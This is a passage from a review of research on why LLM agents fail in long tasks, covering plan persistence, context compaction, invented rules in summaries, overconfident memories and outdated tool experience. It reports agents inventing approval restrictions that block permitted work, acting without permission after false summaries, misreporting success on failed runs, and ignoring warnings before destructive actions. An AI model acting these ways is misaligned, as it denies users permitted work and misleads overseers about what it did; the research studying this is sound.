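In the four tasks after the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 28.7 actions under drift, about 19 more than the 9.8 it used without drift. It called the next label in the chain in 11.0% of the cases where it could have, almost the same rate as choosing randomly among the labels it knew (10.8%). Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better than chance. Neither model had identified all 28 tools before the first change, so the guarantee of six calls did not apply, but their search was still far from efficient. These agents reacted to the change by abandoning the old label and searching widely, but they made little use of what they had already learned.

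More reasoning before each action raised completion rates under drift. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 10% to 90%, and Sonnet 5's from 60% to 100%. At the higher setting, Sonnet 5 wasted fewer calls on labels it had already explored, but it did not follow the chain more often.

With random timeouts, by contrast, the agent should repeat the failed call. Sonnet 5 did so immediately after 71.8% of timeouts, whereas GPT-OSS 20B never did. Across the conditions with meaningless labels, Gemini 3.5 Flash's failed sessions always ended when it ran out of actions, while GPT-5.4's always ended when it chose to stop early. Averaging the two would wrongly suggest that both models are moderately persistent.

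### Which failures grow with the length of a task?

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* compares shorter and longer versions of tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. Success rates fell in all four settings, and usually dropped sharply at some point instead of declining evenly. With the robot arms, for example, GPT-5 agents completed 93% of the shortest tasks and 7% of the longest.

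A language model then sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven types. On a test set of 40 runs, its labels agreed well with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.84). According to the paper, planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks grow longer. But the paper breaks down its published percentages by setting and model, not by length, so they don't show which types grew or by how much. Planning errors were the most common type in all four settings, from 36.7% of failures with operating-system commands to 94.9% with robot arms. The robot figure is high partly because the agent wrote a complete plan before a simulator carried it out, so the agent had no chance to replan.

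The failure type closest to plan persistence is "history error accumulation", which covers repeating a failed click and building on a step that did not work. It accounted for 0.1% of the failures with operating-system commands and did not occur in the other settings. This is surprisingly low, and may result from how the failures were sorted. If each run counts towards only one type, a run that starts with a planning error and then repeats a useless action thirty times is likely to count as a planning error.

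In one of the paper's example traces, a shopping agent opens an address and gets a browser error page. It remarks that the address might be wrong, but opens the same address again, then a third time after another error. In the terms of Wang and colleagues' protocol, the agent acknowledged the contrary evidence without acting on it. A label that records only what first went wrong, such as an unreachable page, would omit this repetition.

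### Acting without the decisive record

In the failures above, agents received a result and did too little with it. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where agents never receive a result they need. Its benchmark has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent has to find the right charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that the refund conditions hold. A program checks the record of the run to see whether the agent obtained each fact before it acted. A correct refund still counts as a failure if the agent had not established that it was due.

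Agents often acted too soon. In cases that called for a single action, 37% to 67% of attempts came before the agent had all the required evidence, depending on the model and scaffold. Once the evidence was complete, agents in nine of the ten model-scaffold combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time. In cases where the right response was to investigate and then do nothing, agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs.

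Poor judgement of the rules doesn't seem to be the main cause. Lin and colleagues tested three of the combinations on the same cases in two ways. The agents were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to allow, block or defer a proposed action, but succeeded in at most 52% of cases when they had to gather the evidence and act themselves.

The researchers then took 43 single-action cases and made one decisive record unavailable. Agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash acted much less often than before, but still did so in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the missing record, though it may not have seen that the record was missing before it acted. A record that contradicted a requirement had a stronger effect, lowering the share of runs with an action by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage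 points in the cases where the researchers could construct one.

The agent needs to know that the refund conditions hold, finds no record either way, and proceeds as if it had confirmed them. This is closer to treating an assumption as fact. It differs from plan persistence because a missing record is not evidence against a plan.

Lin and colleagues tried several ways of making the gap more noticeable. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Showing the agent the relevant tool responses reduced the number of actions for all three models, but the reduction was statistically clear only for Qwen. The strongest effect came when the requester claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The models then acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, perhaps because the claim drew attention to a record they could not see. The experiment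 involved one type of task and no Claude or GPT models, so it is uncertain how far the result extends.

### Loops without an error message

*Vending-Bench* (2025) gives an early example of agents acting on something that had not happened. Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, and agents rarely recovered. Typical causes were misjudged delivery dates and forgotten orders. In one run, an agent assumed that its goods had arrived before they had, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It eventually declared the business closed and treated the continuing daily fee as a crime to report. The failures did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up, so a shortage of space is unlikely to be the main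 explanation.

In that case the environment rejected the attempts to restock, but Armin Catovic (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, describes loops in which every call worked. The company Funnel uses agents to answer questions about its internal data, and it randomly assigned new tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 sent the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to retrieve more data from a tool that displayed only the first 20 rows. The query succeeded each time and returned the same preview.

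This is still plan persistence by the definition used for coding agents. The second identical preview was evidence that repeating the query would not produce more rows, and it stayed in the agent's context for the rest of the run. But a scaffold that checks for error messages would not have detected a problem, and even a count of successful calls would have been misleading, since it rose with every useless repetition.

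Catovic attributes the problem partly to the surrounding system. Some saved instructions referred to database tables that did not exist, some tool descriptions were ambiguous, and the system had no safeguards against repeated calls. Opus 4.8 coped with most of these faults, so the model mattered too. Over the whole test, GLM-5.2 averaged 19 tool calls per task and Opus 4.8 averaged 11. GLM-5.2 responded to each request more than twice as fast but took 14% longer to finish a task. This is one company's account of two extreme runs, with no measure of how often such loops occur.

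### How these settings differ from coding

Coding agents often receive clearer feedback. A failing test shows which function failed and may give the expected and actual values. Rahman and colleagues found that tests and error messages helped agents recover from mistakes they had not noticed. Graphical programs are less likely to provide such tests. The reimbursement portal accepts an incorrect claim, and an empty list of files can have more than one cause. The agent may have to judge by eye whether an edited image or video is right.

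*OSWorld 2.0* offers some evidence that this matters. Results on software might lead one to expect agents to succeed at short tasks, but among tasks that people can finish in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. The researchers attribute this mainly to tasks that require quick reactions or visual checks, such as closing a moving window. Length still had an effect, and none of the models they compared completed any task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes.

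The difference in feedback is a matter of degree. Coding agents also encounter silent failures, such as the directory change that printed nothing, and their own tests can miss a mistake, while some business software rejects a wrong entry and explains exactly why. An agent's chances of noticing a failed plan probably depend less on whether it writes code than on whether its next observation would look different if the plan were wrong.

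Coding agents can also undo more of what they have done. If a coding agent spoils a file, it can usually restore an earlier version and start again with a new plan. Office work has fewer such safeguards. In one audio-editing run in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of recordings anyway, and filled the disk. It could presumably have fixed this by deleting the recordings. In another run, however, an agent met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly forced an office program to close, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, which may make unsaved work impossible to recover.

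Some actions in software development are just as final. One agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting service along with a secret access key, and removing the key afterwards would not help if someone had already copied it. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' refund cases, an agent that discovers its mistake after paying can still change its plan, but it may need the customer's cooperation to get the money back.

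## What happens when an agent relies on its own notes and summaries?

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built its scaffold. On each turn, the model received a screenshot and some data from the game's memory, then chose which buttons to press. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the record of those turns, and every 1,000 turns, the agent compressed the existing summaries again. It also kept a list of three main goals and several others for things such as exploration and contingency plans.

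False statements about the game got into the agent's goals and summary, and the agent could take a very long time to remove them. The report calls this context poisoning. The false statements persisted partly because the model reread the summary on every turn and drew on earlier summaries when writing later ones. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini criticised the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations, but it read the same context, so it may have had little to check a statement against. The map was better protected from false statements because the scaffold filled it in automatically as the agent explored.

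One agent playing one game can't show how common this is, but several studies from 2026 measure parts of the problem. A summary or note can omit something the agent needs, include something nobody established, or preserve something that was true when the agent wrote it but has since changed.

### How compaction works

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, divide the context into four parts at the moment of compaction. P is the fixed prompt, which holds the scaffold's instructions and the user's task. M_{t−1} is the previous summary, H_t is the history since then, and R_t is the latest action with its result. A compressor, often the same model working from a different instruction, reads all four and writes a new summary, M_t. The scaffold then deletes M_{t−1} and H_t, and the agent continues from

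P + M_t + R_t,

where the plus signs mean that one text follows another.

M_t is now the only record in the context of what it replaced. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever a compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session. The next compaction starts from M_t, so it can't bring the missing material back. The agent can still reopen a file or repeat a search, but only if it realises that something is missing.

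The compressor usually has to do more than record events. In *RECAP* (2026), for example, the model writes a handoff summary for another agent, covering progress, key decisions, important constraints and clear next steps. The model has to decide what those next steps should be, so it also does some of the planning.

Suppose the scaffold had compacted the invoicing run from the first section after step 4. A plausible summary would be: "Decision: correct the tax rate in settings.ini. Done: rate changed from 0 to 0.07. Open: test still fails; clear the cache and rerun." This summary is useful and accurately describes what the agent did, but it omits the word "probably" from step 2. After compaction, the model could no longer reread its guess in the original wording. The decision and the next step both depend on that guess, and nothing in the summary identifies it as one.

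### What a summary leaves out

User instructions seem especially easy to lose. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from a test suite called ConPACT, in which compactors kept on average 17% of the constraints users had set. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them in the context preserved most of them.

The same paper suggests that this loss comes from rewriting the context, not from shortening it. Its evidence is that on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the software problems described earlier, agents solved as many problems when placeholders replaced old observations as when a model summarised them. This is weak support because the comparison measured how many problems agents solved, not whether constraints survived. It does show that agents can often do without the full text of old observations.

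*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains why an agent can still finish its work after a summary omits a rule. The agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that the user stated only in the conversation. A test that examines only the finished work may therefore miss the loss, unless the work itself breaks the rule.

The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example from a web research task in which the scaffold summarised at fixed intervals. One summary came in the middle of the agent's reasoning and erased four facts the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess. If the scaffold instead waits until the context is nearly full, the model keeps reading outdated and mistaken text in the meantime.

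In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of methods for compressing what models remember, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) explain that summaries lose needed information because the compressor has to choose what to keep before it knows what later steps will require, and it can't undo the choice. They also observe that researchers almost never measure the effect of repeated compaction, although long-running agents compact the same memory many times. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests a single compaction by taking runs that succeeded, compacting their context partway through, and checking whether the agent can still complete the task from there. Because the original run succeeded from that point, a failure is a reason to suspect the summary, though an agent may also fail a second attempt by chance.

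Lost information can make an agent look more persistent than it is. If a summary omits three failed attempts at a repair, the agent may try the same repair a fourth time. This isn't plan persistence as defined earlier, because the evidence against the repair is no longer in the agent's context. An observer who reads the full log instead of what the model read at that step could easily mistake it for plan persistence.

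### What a summary adds

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Of these, 21 request the decisions made so far (18 prompts), the remaining work (17), or both. Claude Code is not included because its prompt isn't public.

Min and Chen examined what such prompts produce by running an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, such as messaging, music and payments. The compressor, which came from the open-source agent system OpenClaw, wrote 667 summaries under five fixed headings. Another model, Jev, then judged whether each entry contained information from an environment output or from the previous summary.

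| Heading in the summary | Entries | Entries without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The shares without a source are upper bounds, because Jev tends to reject entries that have one. Entries without a source also need not be wrong. Some may only repeat the task, because this analysis doesn't count the user's instruction as a source and OpenClaw puts the user's request at the top of the last section in every summary. With 667 summaries, such repeats may make up about half of the 1,384 entries in that section. Min and Chen found that entries without a source were correct almost as often as those with one (90.6% against 92.2%). The table therefore shows how much of a summary comes from the compressor's own reasoning, but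 is weak evidence of how much of it is wrong.

Only 20.5% of the decisions and open tasks without a source reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% three summaries later. Yet each summary contained about four such entries, so the compressor kept writing new ones. The method may underestimate how long entries survive, because it matches them by wording and could count a thoroughly reworded entry as gone. It also accepts the previous summary as a source, so something the compressor invented at one compaction can count as supported at the next.

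Min and Chen then traced each failed run back to the action that caused the failure. They set aside nine of the 44 failures because the benchmark's own solution was inconsistent. In 29 of the remaining 35, the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the environment's output, three were contradicted by it, and four were supported.

In one of these tasks, the agent must reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request", so it has to find out which titles the friend wants and select those from a note. The compressor recorded the open task as "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message", which left out the condition that made the task difficult. After compaction, the agent sent every title in the note, including films the friend had not asked for. The user's instruction was still in the context, since the scaffold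 never compresses it, but the agent acted on the shorter version in the summary.

Rewritten conditions of this kind accounted for 15 of the 29 failures. In five others, the summary included an instruction to report a result that the task didn't call for, and in three it contained a claim that an output refuted. One of these three summaries listed a payment total for a roommate that didn't match the transactions the agent had retrieved, and the agent used the wrong figure in the final sum.

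The figure of 29 out of 35 calls for some caution because the 35 runs come from only ten task scenarios, and nine of the runs share a single scenario. Language models did the tracing, although a second round of tracing agreed with the first in every run on whether the action followed a summary entry. The analysis also covers only failed runs. Agents in successful runs presumably carry out summary entries too, since an agent whose history is gone has to work from its summary.

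### Checking each entry against a source

A stronger test is to remove the unsupported entries and see whether the agent does better. Min and Chen's filter, Source-Judged Compaction, splits a new summary into entries and uses a keyword search to find passages in the environment's outputs that resemble each one. Jev reads the entries, these passages and the previous summary, then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from the passages or the previous summary. The filter deletes entries with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent receives the shortened summary, which is also the starting point for the next compaction.

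In one case, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The compressor recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. But the log marked each habit yes or no, so the agent should have set meditation to "no". It failed the task in two of three runs. Jev gave the compressor's entry a probability of 0.15, so the filter removed it. Without that entry, the agent followed the user's own words and succeeded in all three runs.

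Min and Chen tested the filter on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email. They measured reliability as the share of tasks an agent solved in all three runs. In a variant, the compressor rather than Jev judged the entries.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Summaries | Filtered by Jev | Filtered by the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
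| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

Jev's filter raised reliability by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The largest gain is about 15 of 168 tasks. The smallest is two of 95, which could easily be chance, and the average success rate in that setting fell by one point. When the compressor acted as the judge, it deleted a similar share of entries but made agents less reliable in three of the four settings, so shorter summaries alone can't explain the gains.

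Deleting entries helps even though about nine in ten of them are correct, probably because the user's instruction stays in the context. If the filter deletes a correct restatement of the task, the agent can usually work it out again from the instruction, whereas a wrong restatement can mislead it. Agents don't always recover what was deleted, though. On one task, the filter removed a correct note that limited a message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the limit from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of three runs.

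The filter also checks only where an entry comes from, so if an agent misreads a real output, the filter keeps the resulting entry. Min and Chen triggered compaction at about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on AppWorld and 2,000 on OfficeBench, far below what the models can read, so that every task would be long enough to need it. In ordinary use, compaction is rarer and each summary replaces far more text, so it is uncertain how much the filter would help.

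### Rules that nobody gave

An invented permission or prohibition can do more harm than an invented detail. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how often such rules appear and whether they change what the agent does next. The tasks involve keeping records, publishing reports and changing code. A ledger hidden from the agent lists which actions it may take, which it may not, and which need approval from a named person. After compaction the agent sees only the system prompt and its own summary, whereas in Min and Chen's tests it could still see the user's request.

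In the main test on new tasks, 1.2% of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that the ledger didn't support. For unsupported permissions, the figures were 0.1% and 1.3%. These rates are far lower than Min and Chen's because Chu counted only rules that conflicted with the ledger, not every entry without a source. They are probably too low, since two instances of Claude Opus 5.5 read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. The two instances agreed closely with each other, but less well with Chu's own reading of 60 cases (kappa of 0.38).

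To test whether a false rule affects the agent, Chu restored the environment to its state at compaction and let the agent continue from there eight times. Four runs used the original summary, and four used the same summary with neutral filler in place of the false sentences.

False permissions in summaries affected what agents did. In one run, a person approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval and a condition attached to it. Over two sets of replays, agents acted without permission in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries and 7 of 120 with the edited ones. Chu decided to combine these two sets only after seeing the results, and all the improvement in them came from gpt-oss-20b. In a later set, agents acted without permission in 17 of 48 runs with the original summaries and 11 of 48 with the edited ones. When agents continued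 with their full history, they never acted without permission in the first two sets and did so in 4 of 48 runs in the later one.

The evidence on restrictions is mixed. On the tasks Chu used to develop the method, the agent asked for confirmation in 98% of runs with the false restriction and 59% of runs with it removed. But in the test on new tasks, which Chu had specified in advance, removing the restriction only reduced the number from 126 to 119 of 148 runs, which is compatible with no effect. A follow-up found a somewhat larger drop, mostly in one model, but Chu does not count it as a replication.

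This may be because the restrictions had different origins. On the new tasks, the agent had often asked to publish to the wrong place and been rejected. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing needed approval, although it could publish to the right place without it. Deleting this sentence didn't tell the agent where to publish, so it still asked. Across 59 such summaries, the deletion lowered the number of runs with a request only from 197 to 190 out of 236. Naming the permitted place lowered it to 48.

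The false restrictions often began before compaction. In 46 of the 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had already connected the action with approval in its reasoning, often as a guess such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". Chu replaced a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval", with one stating that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. The share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. However, the new sentence was true in every task. Where an approval requirement is unwritten, the sentence could lead an agent to skip an approval it needs.

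These were small models on artificial tasks. Chu also relays reports from OpenAI of similar summaries while training its own models. In one case, the agent invented task restrictions before compaction and obeyed them afterward.

### How a guess becomes a fact

A summary can also change how certain a claim sounds. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied this in memory products, which extract facts from conversations and store them for later sessions. Kwon tried five phrasings of a user's casual remark that someone called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, stored all five as established facts. A control system that saved each message word for word did not do this. When Kwon ran mem0 with four different extraction models, each model turned at least four of the five remarks into firm statements.

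Kwon then left out the memory products and put the claim directly into an agent's prompt, worded in different ways. The agent had to decide whether to grant requests for access. Alice was actually a viewer, so granting her administrator access was wrong. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
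|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, from a forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| She is reportedly an admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| She is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% figure recurs because the models granted everything an administrator would be allowed, so it reflects the mix of requests. Confident wording was enough, and citing an official source added nothing. "Probably" made the two Claude models hold back completely and the others partly. "Reportedly" had almost no effect, although the newer GPT-5.4 discounted such wording in a further test. When the memory falsely gave an administrator a lower clearance, the three models that Kwon tested refused her legitimate requests, so they were not simply inclined to grant requests.

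Kwon's results suggest that omitting "probably" from the invoicing summary could make a big difference, at least for some models. But the results come from a few constructed scenarios, and most of the models are old.

Kwon also tried adding an instruction to keep the user's degree of certainty when writing the memory. Wrong grants after uncertain remarks fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that were originally firm. Labeling a firm statement "unverified" worked less well. With memories from mem0, the five models still wrongly granted 28% to 52% of requests. Telling the agent to distrust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

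*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which labels worked better. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, stored memories conveyed more authority than their sources justified. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed. Labels may work better when they state what a memory can be used for than when they only cast doubt on it, but the two tests differ in too many ways to tell.

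### Notes that were once true

An agent's accurate note can become outdated before the agent reads it. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice had really been an administrator, but her access ended later. When the conversation mentioned this, both memory products updated their records and the agent granted nothing improper. When the change happened outside the conversation, they kept the old statement with no sign that it might have expired, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

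*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) examines what happens when an agent's knowledge of its tools goes out of date between tasks. The relabelled tools in the previous section, by contrast, changed within a session. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in the "attendees" field. The calendar service then renames the field to "guests". For the next meeting, the agent's tool definition contains the new name, but the agent still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting without participants, and the agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

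The experiment gave six models the same final task under three conditions: with no earlier task, with valid experience from the current version of the service, or with outdated experience from the other version. Some changes between versions renamed a field or altered its values, while others kept the same numbers but changed their meaning, for example by making 4 instead of 1 the highest priority. When the documentation left out what the numbers meant, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of runs, those with valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of change, and those with outdated experience in 26% to 49%.

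The experienced agents had largely stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% searched it before their first attempt, whether or not their experience was valid. More practice lowered the success rate of agents with outdated experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. One agent noticed that the field it wanted was missing from the current definition and reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." When the documentation was complete, the agent reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

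The failure also occurred without a summary. Outdated experience did the most harm when the earlier task was still in the conversation, lowering success by 53 percentage points compared with valid experience. The loss was between 20 and 30 points when the agent instead kept a memory file, retrieved old notes or reused a saved script. Agents with notes consulted the documentation more often, but Xu and colleagues did not test why.

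Telling agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read the documentation raised it to 99%, but only when the instruction was next to the user's request and the documentation contained the answer. The same instruction in the system prompt lowered success to 29%. Checking the stored result after each action was more dependable. It raised success to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation, but required more than twice as many model calls.

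Agents also seem to copy the habit of checking their results from earlier tasks. When the researchers wrote the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, 84% of agents with outdated experience made the same check in the final task, and 88% succeeded. Experiments that use histories written this way may therefore underestimate how often outdated experience causes failure.

### Is the writer at fault, or the reader?

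When an agent acts on a false summary, the compressor may have written it badly, or the agent may have trusted it too easily. To tell which happened, researchers have to change either the compressor or the agent and keep the other fixed. This is harder when the same model does both jobs, as in Min and Chen's experiments and nearly all of Chu's.

Min and Chen's filter changes only the summary, so where it improves results, the deleted entries must have contributed to the failures. But in the film and habit-log cases, the agent also erred by relying on the summary's interpretation of the task, even though the user's original instruction was in the context all along. Once the filter had removed the entry about meditation, the same agent understood the instruction correctly, so it could evidently interpret the task itself. Min and Chen attribute this reliance to the agent's inability to distinguish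 entries the environment established from those the compressor inferred. Their results are consistent with this, but they did not test whether marking the inferred entries would have been enough to prevent the failures.

Chu's replays give more direct evidence that a false sentence can influence the agent that reads it. In a separate check, Chu planted a false approval in the summary, and the agent took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. With neutral filler in place of the false sentence, it did so once. When Chu kept the false sentence and added the true permissions below it, the agent still took the action in 42 runs, so the true information only partly overrode the false statement. Invented restrictions come partly from earlier causes, namely a vague system prompt and guesses the agent made before any compaction.

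Kwon's study comes closest to fully separating the writer's errors from the reader's, because it varies the memory system and the model that reads from it independently. The memory systems turned uncertain remarks into firm statements, but preserving the original remarks word for word helped only one of the five reading models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted fewer requests when it saw the casual wording, while the other four granted as many as before. Preserving signs of doubt is therefore of limited use if the reading model ignores them. Even a model that notices them may not act on them. In 18 of the 19 cases where Sonnet wrongly granted a request because Alice was "reportedly" an administrator, its reasoning mentioned the weak evidence.

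The notes in *Experience Rot* were correct when the agent wrote them, and recording the service's version in a memory file reduced the loss only from 27 to 20 percentage points. The agent reading the notes often had the current definition available but didn't use it. Agents may give their own earlier work more credit than they would give someone else's, but none of these four studies isolates the effect of authorship.

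A second source of information can make up for both kinds of fault. When Kwon gave three of the models an official directory as well as the false memory, they followed the directory, made no wrong grants and still approved legitimate requests without referring them to anyone. The directory was always right in this test, but in practice it could be out of date too. An agent also has to consult a second source before it can notice a conflict, and the experienced agents in Xu and colleagues' tests seldom consulted one.

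## Do errors merely add up, or does one error make the next more likely?

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, even if it is as reliable at the last step as at the first. In controlled experiments, some language models also made more mistakes when their context contained their own wrong answers, an effect called self-conditioning. The effect did not appear in the one family of thinking models tested, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. It is uncertain how much self-conditioning contributes to the failures of agents in practical use, because a difficult task can also cause repeated errors.

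### Errors that only add up

Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, no step influences another, and the agent can't repair a mistake. The chance that two steps are both correct is p × p. For t steps it is

P(success) = p^t.

The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this chance falls to one half. Setting p^t equal to 0.5 and taking natural logarithms gives

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

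An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in about 37% of runs. Its horizon, the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake, is 69. At 99.9% accuracy, the horizon is 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. The paper presents the calculation's assumptions as a simplification, and one of them, that accuracy per step stays constant, did not hold in its experiments.

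### Errors that lead to more errors

Now suppose the agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% of steps after it. The chance of a flawless 100-step run is still 37%, and the horizon is still 69 steps, because a flawless run never reaches the higher error rate.

The number of errors does change. Under either assumption, 63.4% of runs contain a first error, and the agent takes an average of 36.6 steps after it (counting zero for flawless runs). The expected number of errors in 100 steps is therefore

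- 0.634 + 36.6 × 0.01 ≈ 1.0 with a constant error rate
- 0.634 + 36.6 × 0.10 ≈ 4.3 with the higher rate after the first error.

| Over 100 steps | Always 1% | 1%, then 10% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flawless run | 37% | 37% |
| Average number of errors | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Chance of at most two errors | 92% | 45% |
| Average error rate at step 100 | 1.0% | 6.7% |

These two agents score the same if only flawless runs count. But if each has time to repair at most two errors, one succeeds in 92% of runs and the other in 45%. This difference matters because many agent tasks allow repairs, and most of the successful coding runs described earlier contained an error.

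As the last row of the table suggests, researchers can detect the difference by measuring accuracy at every step, including those that follow a mistake. But the error rate could also rise by step 100 because long contexts make a model less reliable, whatever they contain. To separate the two causes, researchers have to change the contents of the history while keeping its length the same.

### Histories with planted errors

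In Sinha and colleagues' main task, the model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the value and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words), so it can go wrong only in carrying out the plan.

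The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models could look up values or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they made more errors when they had to keep a running total.

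Sinha and colleagues score each turn by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a single mistake counts only once. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so the length of the context did some harm by itself. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. The histories had the same number of turns, so length can't explain this additional fall.

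Larger models were better at long tasks than smaller ones, but no better at handling errors in the history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the researchers planted more errors in it.

The experiment is good evidence that errors in the history can cause further errors. It doesn't show how many further errors they cause in an ordinary run, because that depends on how many the model makes by itself. One mistake in 100 turns may not have the same effect as a history that is half wrong.

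### Thinking, self-checks and shorter histories

Planted errors had no such effect on Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, whose accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may make it less inclined to continue a text the way it began. The experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each new turn more independently.

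In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the thinking models did not refer to their earlier answers. Presumably they didn't need to, because all the words and their values were still in the context, so they could add everything up again. An agent can't always start over this way. If compaction has removed an earlier result, the agent may have only its own summary to work from.

Planted errors still lowered the accuracy of Gemma3 models that were prompted to reason step by step. This comparison is less clean, because these models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, and the researchers had to invent reasoning to go with the planted errors.

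Sinha and colleagues also told models to check the previous total before each new word and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models did better in the early turns, but the checks filled their context sooner, and accuracy then dropped more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check itself and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating.

Gemma3 12B could keep going for longer when it saw only its most recent turns, and the improvement grew as the researchers reduced the number of turns it saw. However, the model needs only the last total and the next word for this task, while an agent repairing software may still need something it read at the start. A context reset, which is based on the same idea, could therefore remove information the agent needs, and this experiment does not measure that risk.

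### Repeated mistakes in more realistic tasks

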